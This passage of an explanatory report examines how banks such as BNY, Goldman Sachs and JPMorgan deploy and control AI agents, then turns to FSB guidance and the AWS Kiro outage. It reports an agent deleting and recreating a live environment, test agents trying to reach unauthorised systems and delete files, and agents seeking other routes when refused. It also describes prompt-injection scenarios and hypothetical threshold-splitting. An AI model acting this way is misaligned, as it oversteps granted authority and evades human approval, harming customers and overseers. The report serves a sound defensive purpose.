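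An email address lets an agent ask for help instead of guessing, which is safer, but it also opens another route for prompt injection. That risk depends heavily on whether the addresses accept mail from outside the bank, which neither Axios nor Bousquette reports.

### How many there are

BNY had "dozens" of digital employees in June 2025. It had more than 100 by October, when Vince gave analysts the figure, according to American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms*. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) puts the count at 134 in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) puts it at roughly 140 in April. The latest dated figure is "over 140", from August 18, in Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026).

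Two published figures don't fit this sequence. The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*, from around March 2026, reported that Ben Harrison, an executive at BNY's Pershing business, told a conference the firm had deployed 160 digital employees. BNY also had about 160 "AI solutions", a broader category, in production at one point, so someone may have confused the two. Axios, in its August interview with Vince, dated the first 100 digital employees to "early 2025", which is hard to reconcile with the "dozens" reported that June.

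It is also unclear what BNY counts as a digital employee. In June 2025 it had only two roles, or "personas", and each could exist in a few dozen copies, so "dozens" must have referred to copies. The 140 digital employees could be a handful of jobs copied many times or, if BNY now counts differently, 140 different jobs with a far more varied set of permissions for the bank to manage.

Growth has slowed either way. BNY added about 30 digital employees between October and February, and fewer than about ten over the next six months. Meanwhile, its AI solutions went from 117 at the end of September 2025 to around 220 in April 2026. BNY told Microsoft that it would keep adding digital employees, but most of its new AI solutions evidently don't need their own logins.

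### Repairing code and correcting addresses

The AI Hub took three months to create the first two roles. In one, the agent logs in to company systems, finds a vulnerability in the bank's code and writes a patch, which it passes to a human manager for approval.

The agent therefore does everything up to the approval. Whether it works at level 2 or level 3 of the invoice example depends on whether its own login could release the code if the approval step failed. Leigh-Ann Russell, BNY's chief information officer, did not explain this to the Journal. The manager's review is also demanding. A patch can fix one security flaw and introduce another, or break a program that depends on the old behavior, and reading someone else's code closely enough to notice can take longer than writing it.

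The other role deals with payment instructions. BNY's payments team had to step in by hand thousands of times a day because an instruction lacked a country code, say, or had a malformed address. The bank had tried older automation, which follows a fixed script through each screen. Rachel Lewis, who then led payment operations, told Microsoft that maintaining the scripts took so much effort that people were in effect doing two jobs. In spring 2025 her team and the bank's engineers built an agent for one narrow part of the work:

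1. The agent reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment.
2. It queries a mapping service to work out, for example, whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It checks the country code.
4. It submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

A script breaks when an address arrives in an unexpected format, but a language model can usually still interpret it. The model can also make plausible mistakes, such as choosing the more famous York when the address means another. The reviewer has to catch these mistakes, since a misrouted payment at BNY can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

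Lewis says these validations used to take five or six minutes and now take under 30 seconds. Microsoft does not specify whether the 30 seconds include the human review. Suppose the team handles 3,000 such payments a day. At five and a half minutes each, that is 275 hours, or a day's work for about 34 people. At 30 seconds each, it is 25 hours, or a day's work for about three. If those three also do the reviews, each checks 1,000 corrected payments a day. Half a minute is probably enough to check one address, but few people would check the thousandth as carefully as the first.

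### Client emails and a Treasury bill

BNY has since given agents jobs that need wider access. One handles clients' questions about payments, such as why a transfer hasn't settled. It reads the message, judges how urgent it is, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply, which a human manager reviews before it goes out. Microsoft reports that clients once waited days for an answer and now get one the same day.

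This agent reads text from outside the bank and can look up client records, a combination that attackers look for. An attacker who took over a client's email account could send a message telling the agent to include another client's details in its reply. The human review is a good defense as long as the reviewer checks whose records are in the draft as well as whether it reads well.

BNY's newest step is a pilot in which AI agents, one on each side of the trade, negotiated the price of a US Treasury bill. According to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* (autumn 2026), the agents had to stay within preset limits, and BNY's system recorded their messages, the control checks and the human decisions. BNY wants to extend the pilot to repurchase agreements, a form of short-term lending, and to negotiations among several parties. However, PYMNTS's research arm found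 that 47% of chief financial officers would give agents no access in treasury management.

Authority to negotiate a price differs from authority to correct an address because a reviewer may have no single right answer to check the price against. A preset limit caps the loss on one trade, but an agent could always settle near the worst permitted price without breaking the limit.

### One team for each copy

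Russell told the Journal that BNY assigns each copy of a digital employee to narrow work within a particular team, so that none has broad access to information across the company. This applies the principle of least privilege team by team. Two copies of the payment agent may have the same model and instructions, but each can see only what its team's work requires.

Limiting each copy of an agent to one team should keep the damage within that team's systems if an attacker takes over the copy or it misbehaves. It also gives each copy a manager who understands the work. A single agent serving every payments team would need all of their permissions, and no one manager could judge all its output.

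The arrangement adds some administrative work for BNY, because someone must review and eventually revoke each copy's login. It does not address mistakes that the copies share.

Messages between agents could also weaken the boundary. El Economista's *Bancos de Wall Street aceleran uso de asistentes digitales* (2026), published in July, reports that BNY's digital employees can communicate with each other. If a copy in one team can get a client's records from a copy in another, each has access to more than its own login allows. BNY may well restrict what they can exchange, but El Economista gives no details.

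### The boards that approve agents

BNY has three main bodies that review AI projects before they go live, according to OpenAI's customer story about the bank. A data use review board includes people responsible for areas such as privacy, cybersecurity, intellectual property and outside suppliers. An AI release board, with similar members plus some additional groups, reviews each project again before it goes into production. The Enterprise AI Council provides senior oversight and handles high-impact or unfamiliar cases, and the data use review board updates it daily.

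The whole path has sixteen steps, including compliance checks and evaluations of the model's risks, and a flowchart of it covers a wall of monitors at the bank's Manhattan headquarters. BNY adapted its existing legal and compliance processes for this and built some of the rules into Eliza, which automatically enforces access controls and approval steps and records use. Watt Wanapha, the bank's deputy general counsel, argues that this has made BNY faster, because teams do not have to work out the rules again for each project.

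The boards decide whether an agent may start work but do not review individual payments, so the agent's manager is the main check after launch. Eliza's design makes it easy to swap one model for another, and a swap can alter the behavior of an agent the boards have already approved. Wanapha says BNY constantly re-evaluates its projects as models change, but does not explain whether a new model sends an agent back through all sixteen steps. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reported in November that BNY had integrated Claude into operational workflows, so the question is already relevant.

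### Performance reviews, hiring and retirement

Vince describes managing an agent in much the same terms as managing a person. In a Wall Street Journal podcast quoted by El Economista, he said the human manager of an agent called Payment Pete is responsible for its training, its quality control and something like a performance review.

Managers watch a live dashboard that shows how much work the agent has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed and what reviewers did with its output. IMDA recommends watching the last of these measures.

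BNY's experience shows how hard the measure is to interpret. The payments team noticed that reviewers were sending back some of the agent's responses. Microsoft reports that the responses were not wrong and that the reviewers had habits left over from the old way of working. The team responded with "coaching, recalibration, retraining", though it's unclear how much of that was for the agent and how much for the reviewers. That diagnosis may have been right, but a reviewer who learns that sending work back counts as a bad habit will probably send back less of it, including some that is wrong.

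In May, Microsoft wrote that the bank was also developing what it calls a Digital Employee Agency, a formal process for deciding whether work should go to an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. Michelle O'Reilly, BNY's head of talent, wants managers to be able to describe the work and get a recommendation from the system. The agency would also handle an agent's onboarding and scorecards, and its "offboarding" when a better version arrives.

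Offboarding is the most useful part for security, since an agent's login doesn't automatically disappear when its manager stops using the agent. BNY may soon need it more, because it is exploring a tool that would let any employee record a task and have Eliza draft the instructions for a new digital worker in about an hour, down from weeks. If drafting becomes that easy, the review boards will see many more proposals.

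### The results and who measured them

BNY and its suppliers have published many figures about the benefits:

| Claimed result | Published by | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Contract review takes one hour, down from four, for more than 3,000 vendor agreements a year | OpenAI | How BNY timed the reviews, and whether they are as thorough |
| Payment validation takes under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes | Microsoft | Whether this includes the human review |
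| Open payment investigations down by nearly 80% | Microsoft | The period, and how much of the fall the agent caused |
| Client onboarding more than 20% faster, compliance cases resolved more than 30% faster | PYMNTS | Which AI tools contributed |
| About 40% of code written by AI | PYMNTS | How much of it came from digital employees |

The contract figure implies a saving of about 9,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of five lawyers, which is a real but small gain for a bank with some 48,000 employees. The saving comes from an assistant that compares agreements with the bank's preferred terms. OpenAI lists this assistant among the agents built in Eliza, separately from the digital employees, so the saving is weak evidence about agents with their own logins.

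No outside body appears to have measured any of this. OpenAI and Microsoft do not explain how the numbers, which presumably came from the bank, were calculated. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) repeated the 80% figure in October, but cited only Microsoft for it. OpenAI and Microsoft both sell to BNY and gain from its success. Vince also joined OpenAI's board in the summer of 2026, several months after OpenAI published its story.

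The most independent account is *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* (2026) by Forrester, though the research firm worked with the bank for months, hosted its speakers at a conference and sells the resulting case study. Forrester concludes that the strategy is working and cites BNY's 21% growth in pre-tax income as part of the evidence, but some 130 agents in back-office jobs can't account for much of that growth.

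BNY itself may not have precise figures for every project. In The Stack's *The Big Interview* (2025), Russell said that many organizations get stuck trying to establish an exact dollar or productivity value before putting AI into production, and that avoiding this was part of BNY's success. This is a reasonable way to move fast, but it makes later claims of improvement harder to check, because there may be no careful earlier measurement to compare them with.

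BNY's headcount fell from about 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100 in early 2026, but the bank does not present job cuts as a result of AI. Its finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, described AI as a way to expand capacity. The staff who used to repair payments by hand now spend more time analyzing data quality and help design new tools. In a few years, the bank may have fewer reviewers who know from experience what a bad payment instruction looks like.

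### What BNY has not disclosed

The published accounts give no error rate for any digital employee. They also omit the rate at which managers reject an agent's work, which the dashboard tracks. With both numbers, an outsider could start to judge whether the human review works. A 5% rejection rate could mean that managers catch every error if the agent is wrong 5% of the time, but it would mean they miss at least half of the errors if the agent is wrong 10% of the time.

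BNY and its suppliers don't mention any incidents either. There may have been none, or only small ones that the reviewers caught. Suppliers would be unlikely to report incidents in their case studies, and US bank examiners, who can inspect the systems, keep their findings confidential.

Michael Demissie, BNY's head of applied AI, told Forrester that every action is "fully auditable" and that the system also records the agent's rationale. The record of actions is more reliable than the rationale, because a model's explanation of a choice may not match what produced it. Demissie did not say how long the bank keeps the logs or whether agents could use their logins to alter them.

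It is also unclear who can stop a digital employee, and how fast. Separate logins make it easier to stop a single agent, but if a fault appeared in every copy of the payment agent, the bank would have to disable dozens of logins, unless it can switch off the whole role at once.

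## Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and the tighter controls at US banks

Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase have disclosed much less than BNY about the agents inside their systems. Goldman has named the jobs in which it is testing agents, but has disclosed few of its checks on them. JPMorgan has been clearer about the agents it keeps out. Reuters gave a fuller account of controls across US banks in a November 2026 story, which Business Standard ran as *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The story relies almost entirely on unnamed sources.

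### Goldman Sachs: agents for accounting and onboarding

On February 6, 2026, CNBC reported that Goldman was building agents with Anthropic's Claude model to do accounting and compliance work. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, told CNBC that Anthropic engineers had spent six months inside the bank's technology teams, building the agents with Goldman staff, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Lets AI Agents Do Accounting and Compliance Work*. Goldman had earlier tried a coding assistant, and its engineers concluded that Claude reasoned well enough for harder financial tasks.

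Goldman was testing the agents on reconciling transactions, accounting for trades, vetting clients and onboarding them. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same transaction. If Goldman's books show that it sold 10,000 shares at $50.10 and the buyer's records show $50.01, the totals differ by $900. An agent with read access can find the mismatch and search the trade confirmations for the typing error, but it needs write access to correct the entry. Neither PYMNTS nor AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process-heavy work* (2026) specifies whether Goldman's agents can make such corrections or only propose them.

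Onboarding exposes an agent to more text from outside. Before it accepts a new client, a bank has to establish who the client is, who owns it and whether it faces sanctions, and the client supplies many of the documents. A dishonest applicant could hide instructions in one of them, as a supplier could in an invoice. Wrong clearances are also harder to detect than wrong flags. A wrongly flagged client will complain, so the bank finds out quickly, but it may not learn for years that the agent cleared a money launderer. If reviewers have time for only some of the agent's decisions, they should probably check the clearances first.

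It is unclear whether Goldman's accounting and onboarding agents have launched. PYMNTS writes in its first sentence that Goldman "is deploying" them and a few paragraphs later that they are "being tested". AI News, three days after CNBC's report, described tests and said Goldman had not said when it expected to deploy the agents, though executives had suggested that the early results supported going further. In November, Reuters wrote that all major US banks deploy agents across their businesses, including in payments and wealth management. That presumably includes Goldman, but the statement is too general to show that these particular agents are in use.

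Goldman has described few checks. An AI News subheading mentions human oversight, but the text beneath it is mostly about jobs, and Argenti says there that the rollout was not meant to replace staff, at least for now. The article also says that many institutions have experts review such systems until they mature, but this is about the industry, not Goldman. Neither account covers whose login the agents use, who approves a corrected entry or a new client, or who can stop an agent. It is also unclear what access Anthropic's engineers had, or what access OpenAI's engineers have when they work with Frontier's customers. Citi has relied more on its own platform, Stylus Workspaces, for tasks that run across several applications. PYMNTS argues that in-house platforms let a bank keep control of sensitive data and compliance rules.

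Staffing also affects oversight. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, has made generative AI central to a multiyear plan to control headcount growth. If the number of trades grows faster than the staff, each reviewer will have more of the agents' work to check.

### Which banks count as adopters

The confusion between testing and deploying goes well beyond Goldman. In *An agentic bank?*, an October feature for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment.

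Some surveys count companies that are only testing agents as adopters. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active adoption of agents. This includes 23% that were scaling up or transforming their work with agents and 29% that were only running pilots. By that definition, Goldman's tests in February already made it an adopter.

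Other surveys give very different impressions. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites research by its own survey arm, which found that 95% of large financial firms have widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes. That category includes much more than agents. In February, PYMNTS reported that the same survey arm had found nearly 7% of chief financial officers using agents in live finance workflows and another 5% running pilots. The three surveys asked different people different questions, so all of them may be accurate, but their figures could be used to argue either that finance has adopted AI or that it has barely begun.

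The return on an agent is just as hard to establish. Suppose an analyst takes six hours to put together the file on a new client. An agent drafts it in ten minutes, but a reviewer then needs two hours to check it, and one file in ten is bad enough that an analyst has to start again. The average file still takes 2.6 hours of human work. That is a substantial saving of 3.4 hours, but a bank that announced a cut "from six hours to ten minutes" would overstate the saving by more than two hours a file. Goldman published no performance figures in February. AI News reports that work there now takes much less time, but its sources are unnamed people familiar with the project.

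### JPMorgan Chase: the bank's agents and the customer's

JPMorgan uses agents internally and plans to put them in customer products, but it does not let a customer's own agent operate the customer's account. Chief executive Jamie Dimon announced this position on the bank's third-quarter earnings call. A spokesperson later confirmed that the bank blocks outside agents from acting for retail customers, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments industry publication.

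Personal agents quickly became popular in 2026. Meta's Muse topped the app download charts in September, and OpenAI released an agent called Dots a few weeks later. These agents can cancel a subscription or use a credit card for their owner. To pay a bill from the owner's bank account, an agent needs access to that account.

The easiest way for an outside agent to get into a customer's bank account is for the customer to hand over a password, which creates the same problems as an agent using a clerk's login. JPMorgan forbids this but supports data sharing that the customer has authorized, through an intermediary such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other companies' apps. An agent can use that route to read some information, such as a balance, but can't send money or pay bills.

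Dimon cited the risk to clients and to the company, including the possibility of rogue agents operating in large numbers. One company's agent may act for many customers. If 500,000 JPMorgan customers used the same assistant and a faulty update made it pay their bills twice, the bank would receive a flood of duplicate payments from valid logins. It could not switch the assistant off, because another company runs it, and blocking the logins would lock out the customers too. By contrast, JPMorgan can issue its own agent's login, set its limits, keep its log and disconnect it if something goes wrong. Barring outside agents while using internal ones is therefore consistent, at least on security grounds.

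The policy also suits JPMorgan commercially. Banks hold large sums in accounts that pay little or no interest. A customer who moves $10,000 from an account paying nothing to one paying 4% gains $400 a year, and the bank loses cheap funding. Few people bother to move their money, but an agent could do it for them every week. Bank shares came under pressure in September over this worry, and the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo was among those who raised it. The risk to deposits is smaller if agents cannot operate freely in customer accounts.

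JPMorgan has begun to pilot a similar service of its own, Smart Cash, with a limited group. It forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn the most interest. The Paypers does not report whether Smart Cash can send money to another bank. If it can't, JPMorgan keeps the deposit while the customer gets a better rate.

A bank can have good security reasons for a policy that also protects its profits. JPMorgan was in this position before, when it moved to charge Plaid and other data aggregators for access to customer data. In that dispute too, its security concerns conflicted with technology firms' demands for access. Publishing the conditions under which an outside agent could make payments would help show the bank's motives. Dimon left room for such conditions by ruling out "just any outside agent", and the bank says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has not given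 a date.

The bank has also warned that customers who authorize outside agents may take on liability. If an agent paid the wrong person, the customer could have to bear the loss, a risk few customers are likely to consider when they install an app.

### What banks changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models got into systems at Hugging Face and other organizations while the company was testing them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Several large and mid-sized US banks then set up internal teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses, according to the Reuters story in Business Standard. No bank had suffered such an incident.

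Reuters attributes its account to "banking and industry sources" and does not name any bank that changed its controls. It does give a number of sources for most of the measures:

| Control | What banks are doing | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Restricting the credentials that agents get | Two |
| Credentials | Bringing agents into existing identity and access management | Two |
| Separation from critical systems | Limiting what agents can reach and keeping them apart from critical systems | Four |
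| Working time | Limiting how long an agent can keep working | One |
| Volume | Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Protected logs | Keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach | One |
| Protected logs | Testing, reinforcing or extending access controls, some of which already existed | Three |
| Kill switches | Reviewing ways to disconnect a faulty or compromised agent | Four |
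| Backup processes | Testing how to keep work going after shutting down an agent | One |

The numbers can't be added up because the same person may be the source for several rows. "Industry" sources could also include suppliers that sell security products to banks. Even four sources may describe only a few banks, so the table is better evidence of the direction banks are moving in than of how many have moved.

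#### Credentials

Banks issue, review and cancel logins through an identity and access management system. If an AI agent's login is in that system, the bank checks it in the same periodic reviews as everyone else's.

Restricting an agent's own login achieves little if the agent can find someone else's, so banks are studying how to detect an agent that is using an employee's credentials. A login that opens 3,000 client records in ten minutes or is busy while its owner is on vacation would be easy to spot, but an agent that worked at a human pace during office hours would be much harder to notice. Keeping passwords where agents can't read them is probably the better defense, and one source said that banks are doing this too.

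#### Separation from critical systems

Four sources said that banks are cutting agents off from critical systems and getting better at detecting and stopping harmful activity. Two added that banks keep test environments isolated from the systems they use for daily business, the measure that most directly addresses the July incident.

An agent that corrects payments needs a connection to the payment system, one of a bank's most critical systems, so the bank cannot separate the two completely. It can limit the connection, for instance by letting the agent submit corrections without giving it access to the ledger. Some banks may hold back. One source told Reuters that the July incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models.

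#### Limits on working time and volume

A faulty agent usually continues until somebody notices. Suppose an agent handles 250 loan files an hour, a fault begins at 9 a.m. and staff discover it at 3 p.m., after the agent has mishandled 1,500 files. A daily limit of 400 files would have stopped it before 11 a.m., even if nobody had noticed the fault. Time limits work in much the same way, and both kinds of limit also cap the computing bill.

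If the bank runs ten copies of the agent and gives each a limit of 400, the fault can still spoil 4,000 files. A limit on the number of actions also doesn't restrict their size, and one mistaken transfer can cost more than 400 misspelled addresses. An agent that reaches its limit halfway through a task may leave a half-updated record that someone then has to find and complete. Only one source supports each of these limits, and Reuters gives no figures for either.

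#### Protected logs

One source said that banks need a full activity log for each agent so that investigators can reconstruct an incident and identify the data affected. Banks are separating these logs more firmly from agents to prevent tampering, and are doing the same with passwords and critical security controls.

Three sources said that some of these access controls already existed and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them as needed. Testing the older controls is worthwhile because banks designed many of their defenses for employees and for programs that follow a fixed script.

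All these measures work outside the model. One source concluded from what happened in July that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from doing something its operator doesn't want.

#### Kill switches

Kill switches have as many sources as any other control in the Reuters story, but the four sources describe only a review of the switches. Banks may have found that their switches work, or that some agents have none.

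The banks also want to identify any processes an agent has created. If an agent schedules a midnight job that runs under a different account, the job will start even if the bank revokes the agent's login at 5 p.m. A complete kill switch has to stop the agent and also find and stop everything it started or scheduled, which is hard unless the log has recorded those processes.

#### Backup processes

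A bank will hesitate to use a kill switch if doing so would stop its fraud checks. One source said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

The usual backup for agents is people, and a bank may no longer have enough of them. If agents clear 3,000 fraud alerts a day and an analyst can clear 40, replacing the agents takes 75 analysts. A bank that had kept 20 analysts would clear 800 alerts a day, and its backlog would grow by 2,200 a day. The analysts would also need to have stayed in practice.

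The only named person in the story who comments on the controls is Naresh Raheja, an independent risk specialist who used to work at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. He said banks were putting "much greater emphasis" on monitoring agents after deployment because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal. His comments support the general trend but don't confirm any particular measure.

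### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final guidance on AI for banks and other financial firms on October 15, 2026, about five weeks before the Reuters story. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities, and its decisions are not binding. The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers a "menu" of practices, not an international standard, and "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to refer to it. Following the practices doesn't excuse a firm from local law.

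DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices in the final version. The first four apply to the whole firm and the other eight to individual uses of AI:

1. **Strategy:** Senior leaders make sure that AI fits the firm's business and its appetite for risk.
2. **Accountability:** The firm sets out who is responsible for AI and its risks.
3. **Risk management:** AI goes into the existing risk framework, with records of where the firm uses it.
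4. **Adaptability:** The firm updates its rules and skills as the technology changes.
5. **Risk assessment:** The firm assesses each use before deployment and throughout its life.
6. **Selection:** The choice of model depends on the business need, technical fit and risk.
7. **Data:** The data for training, testing and use is accurate, complete and secure.
8. **Explainability:** The firm understands how a system reaches its results, or adds controls where it can't.
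9. **Performance:** The firm tests and monitors systems regularly.
10. **Human oversight:** Supervision matches the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use.
11. **Cybersecurity:** The firm tests for attacks specific to AI and shares information about them.
12. **Suppliers:** The firm manages its dependence on outside AI providers.

Most of these practices would apply to any software, but several become more demanding with agents. The records in the third practice would have to include every agent and its permissions, and the twelfth applies to a bank like Goldman that builds its agents with a model supplier's engineers.

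The FSB expects more of large firms, and of firms that use AI in critical functions, than of small ones. This makes sense, since a credit union with one customer-service assistant doesn't need the same controls as a global bank. But it also lets a bank truthfully say it follows the guidance while applying only the parts it considers relevant, and an outsider would have difficulty checking.

### When an agent has to ask

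The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between June and October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that, under the final version, more intensive human oversight is critical for higher-risk uses, and firms are told to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. According to the Greek technology publication Infocom, the level of human supervision should depend on the importance and risk of the use, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

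The draft had already suggested human approval for financial transactions above certain thresholds, according to Khaleej Times. A threshold alone is easy to get around, even by accident. Suppose a payments agent needs approval above $10,000 and has a $40,000 bill to pay. If its request goes unanswered, it might find that five payments of $8,000 go through. A bank can close this gap with more triggers, such as a daily total for each supplier, a new payee or a recent change in a supplier's account details. Each trigger adds work for reviewers, so the bank has to decide which risks justify the interruption.

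Like IMDA's framework, the final guidance allows several degrees of human involvement, as ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026) describes. A health insurance claim might need approval every time, while autonomous agents get only high-level supervision. Nobody watches each step under high-level supervision, so triggers make it safer by requiring the agent to stop at risky steps.

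The FSB also wants supervisors to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files cleared has a reason to approve the agent's work, so a trigger that sends the file to that reviewer does little good.

Some actions, such as those that exceed the bank's appetite for risk, need a ban instead of a trigger. The guidance also advises banks to train and deploy agents in secure environments, such as isolated ones with no network connection, where an agent can use only data and tools that the bank has already downloaded. Where isolation is impossible, the bank should limit the agent's interactions with systems, networks and other agents. Many of the most useful banking agents probably can't be isolated, because an agent needs a connection to correct a live payment.

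A case study in the final guidance shows why such limits matter. During testing, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, DIGIT reports. DIGIT does not report how often this happened or whether any attempt succeeded. The insurer found the problem before deployment, as the FSB's advice on testing intends.

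### Are agents like employees?

In its June draft, the FSB said firms could consider adapting their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Khaleej Times presents this as an option, while CNA reports that the FSB said firms should do it. The FSB removed the passage from the final version and instead asked firms to recognize that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS, the FSB added that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts.

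According to CNA, the FSB strengthened its overall advice on agents because of responses to the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The replacement wording is the best evidence of why the FSB dropped this particular phrase.

At a bank like Goldman, a manager might tell a new employee to clear a backlog of unmatched trades by Friday. The employee would understand without being told that writing off every mismatch doesn't count. An agent that the bank scores on the number of open items might write them all off, and the manager may not have thought to forbid it. Just as important, an agent's record is a weaker guide to its future behavior than a person's. A clerk who has worked carefully for two years will probably work carefully in the third, but an agent with the same record may behave differently on the day it gets a new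 tool.

Banks still compare agents to employees. One source told Reuters in November that banks were treating agents "more like employees". Argenti called Goldman's agents a "digital co-worker", and BNY gives its "digital employees" managers and performance reviews.

The disagreement is smaller than the wording suggests. The Reuters source was talking about clearly defined credentials, permissions and limits, and the FSB's final guidance also calls for firm limits on what agents can reach. Personnel systems are a practical place to start, because banks already review employees' permissions when they change jobs and cancel their logins when they leave. They can do the same for agents without a new process.

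Treating an agent like an employee becomes risky when a bank applies the comparison to trust as well as logins. Employees usually gain wider authority as they build a good record, but an agent's record of 100,000 correct small payments shows little about how it would handle large ones or an unfamiliar obstacle. A bank that took the final guidance seriously would retest the agent each time it gained a tool or new instructions, even though few banks would retest a clerk who got new software.

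## Amazon's coding agent and the AWS interruption

In December 2025, a service at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, in February 2026. Amazon replied publicly on February 20 that the cause was a person's mistake in setting up access, not AI.

### What happened in December

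Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025 and sells it by monthly subscription. Engineers give it a task, and it can plan the change, write the code and make the change.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times story, in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the servers, databases and settings on which a service runs. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro did this through CloudFormation, the AWS tool that builds an environment from a template. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, gives no source for that detail.

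Deleting a test system and rebuilding it from a template is often the quickest repair because nobody is using it, but doing the same to a live system cuts off customers until the rebuild finishes and may lose any data the template doesn't cover. Another engineer, Alexey Grigorev, has described a similar failure first-hand. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the software to misidentify which systems were real. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, according to Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support.

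The two accounts of the Kiro interruption compare as follows:

| Point | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A system customers use to manage costs | AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend |
| Place | Mainly affected China | One of two AWS regions in mainland China |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Kiro's action | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied in its public reply |
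| Permissions | The same as the operator's | An engineer's role, "broader than expected" |
| Second person's approval | Not needed, though it normally would be | Mandatory peer review added afterwards |

Both sides agree on the service, the month and the overly broad permissions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes their involvement. The claims about the deletion and how long the interruption lasted come from unnamed employees. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* covers the case but uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" throughout its description, so it does not add independent confirmation.

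Amazon said the interruption affected one of its 39 regions worldwide and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. Quinn objects that Cost Explorer went down for all of AWS's mainland China operation, which AWS runs separately from the rest of its cloud. Both can be right if a single region runs Cost Explorer for the whole operation. Either way, the outage was small compared with the one in October 2025. That failure lasted 15 hours and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

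### Whose permissions Kiro used

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the problem "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Kiro also has an approval step. Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. The broad role explains why a deletion could succeed, but not how it got past this step. Either the engineer had allowed Kiro to act without asking, or Kiro asked and the engineer agreed. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", which makes the first explanation more likely. In the invoice example's terms, Kiro starts at level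 3, and the user, who may be under pressure to finish quickly, can move it to level 4.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The deletion happened because the engineer's role permitted it, nobody else had to approve it, and Kiro chose it. If any one of these had been different, Cost Explorer would have stayed up. Amazon stresses the permission and the newspaper's sources stress the agent's choice, so their accounts are mostly compatible.

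They do conflict over whether it mattered that the tool was an AI agent. Amazon argues that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an equally careful agent would do so more often if it made more changes. If an engineer with too broad a role makes 10 changes a day, 250 days a year, and wrongly deletes a live environment once in 100,000 changes, that is one deletion in 40 years. An equally careful agent making 200 changes a day would do it every two years.

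AWS likewise says in its own security guidance that agents work at greater scale and speed than people, so excessive privileges "carry more potential for unintended consequences".

Agents may also be more inclined to choose deletion. In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it, without any malicious input, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. If the agent learns only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to reach the same goal. The article does not connect this example to Kiro, but it closely matches what the Financial Times's sources described. Amazon had said in February that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

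Amazon is therefore right about the remedy, because a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever command Kiro issued. Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is much harder to defend.

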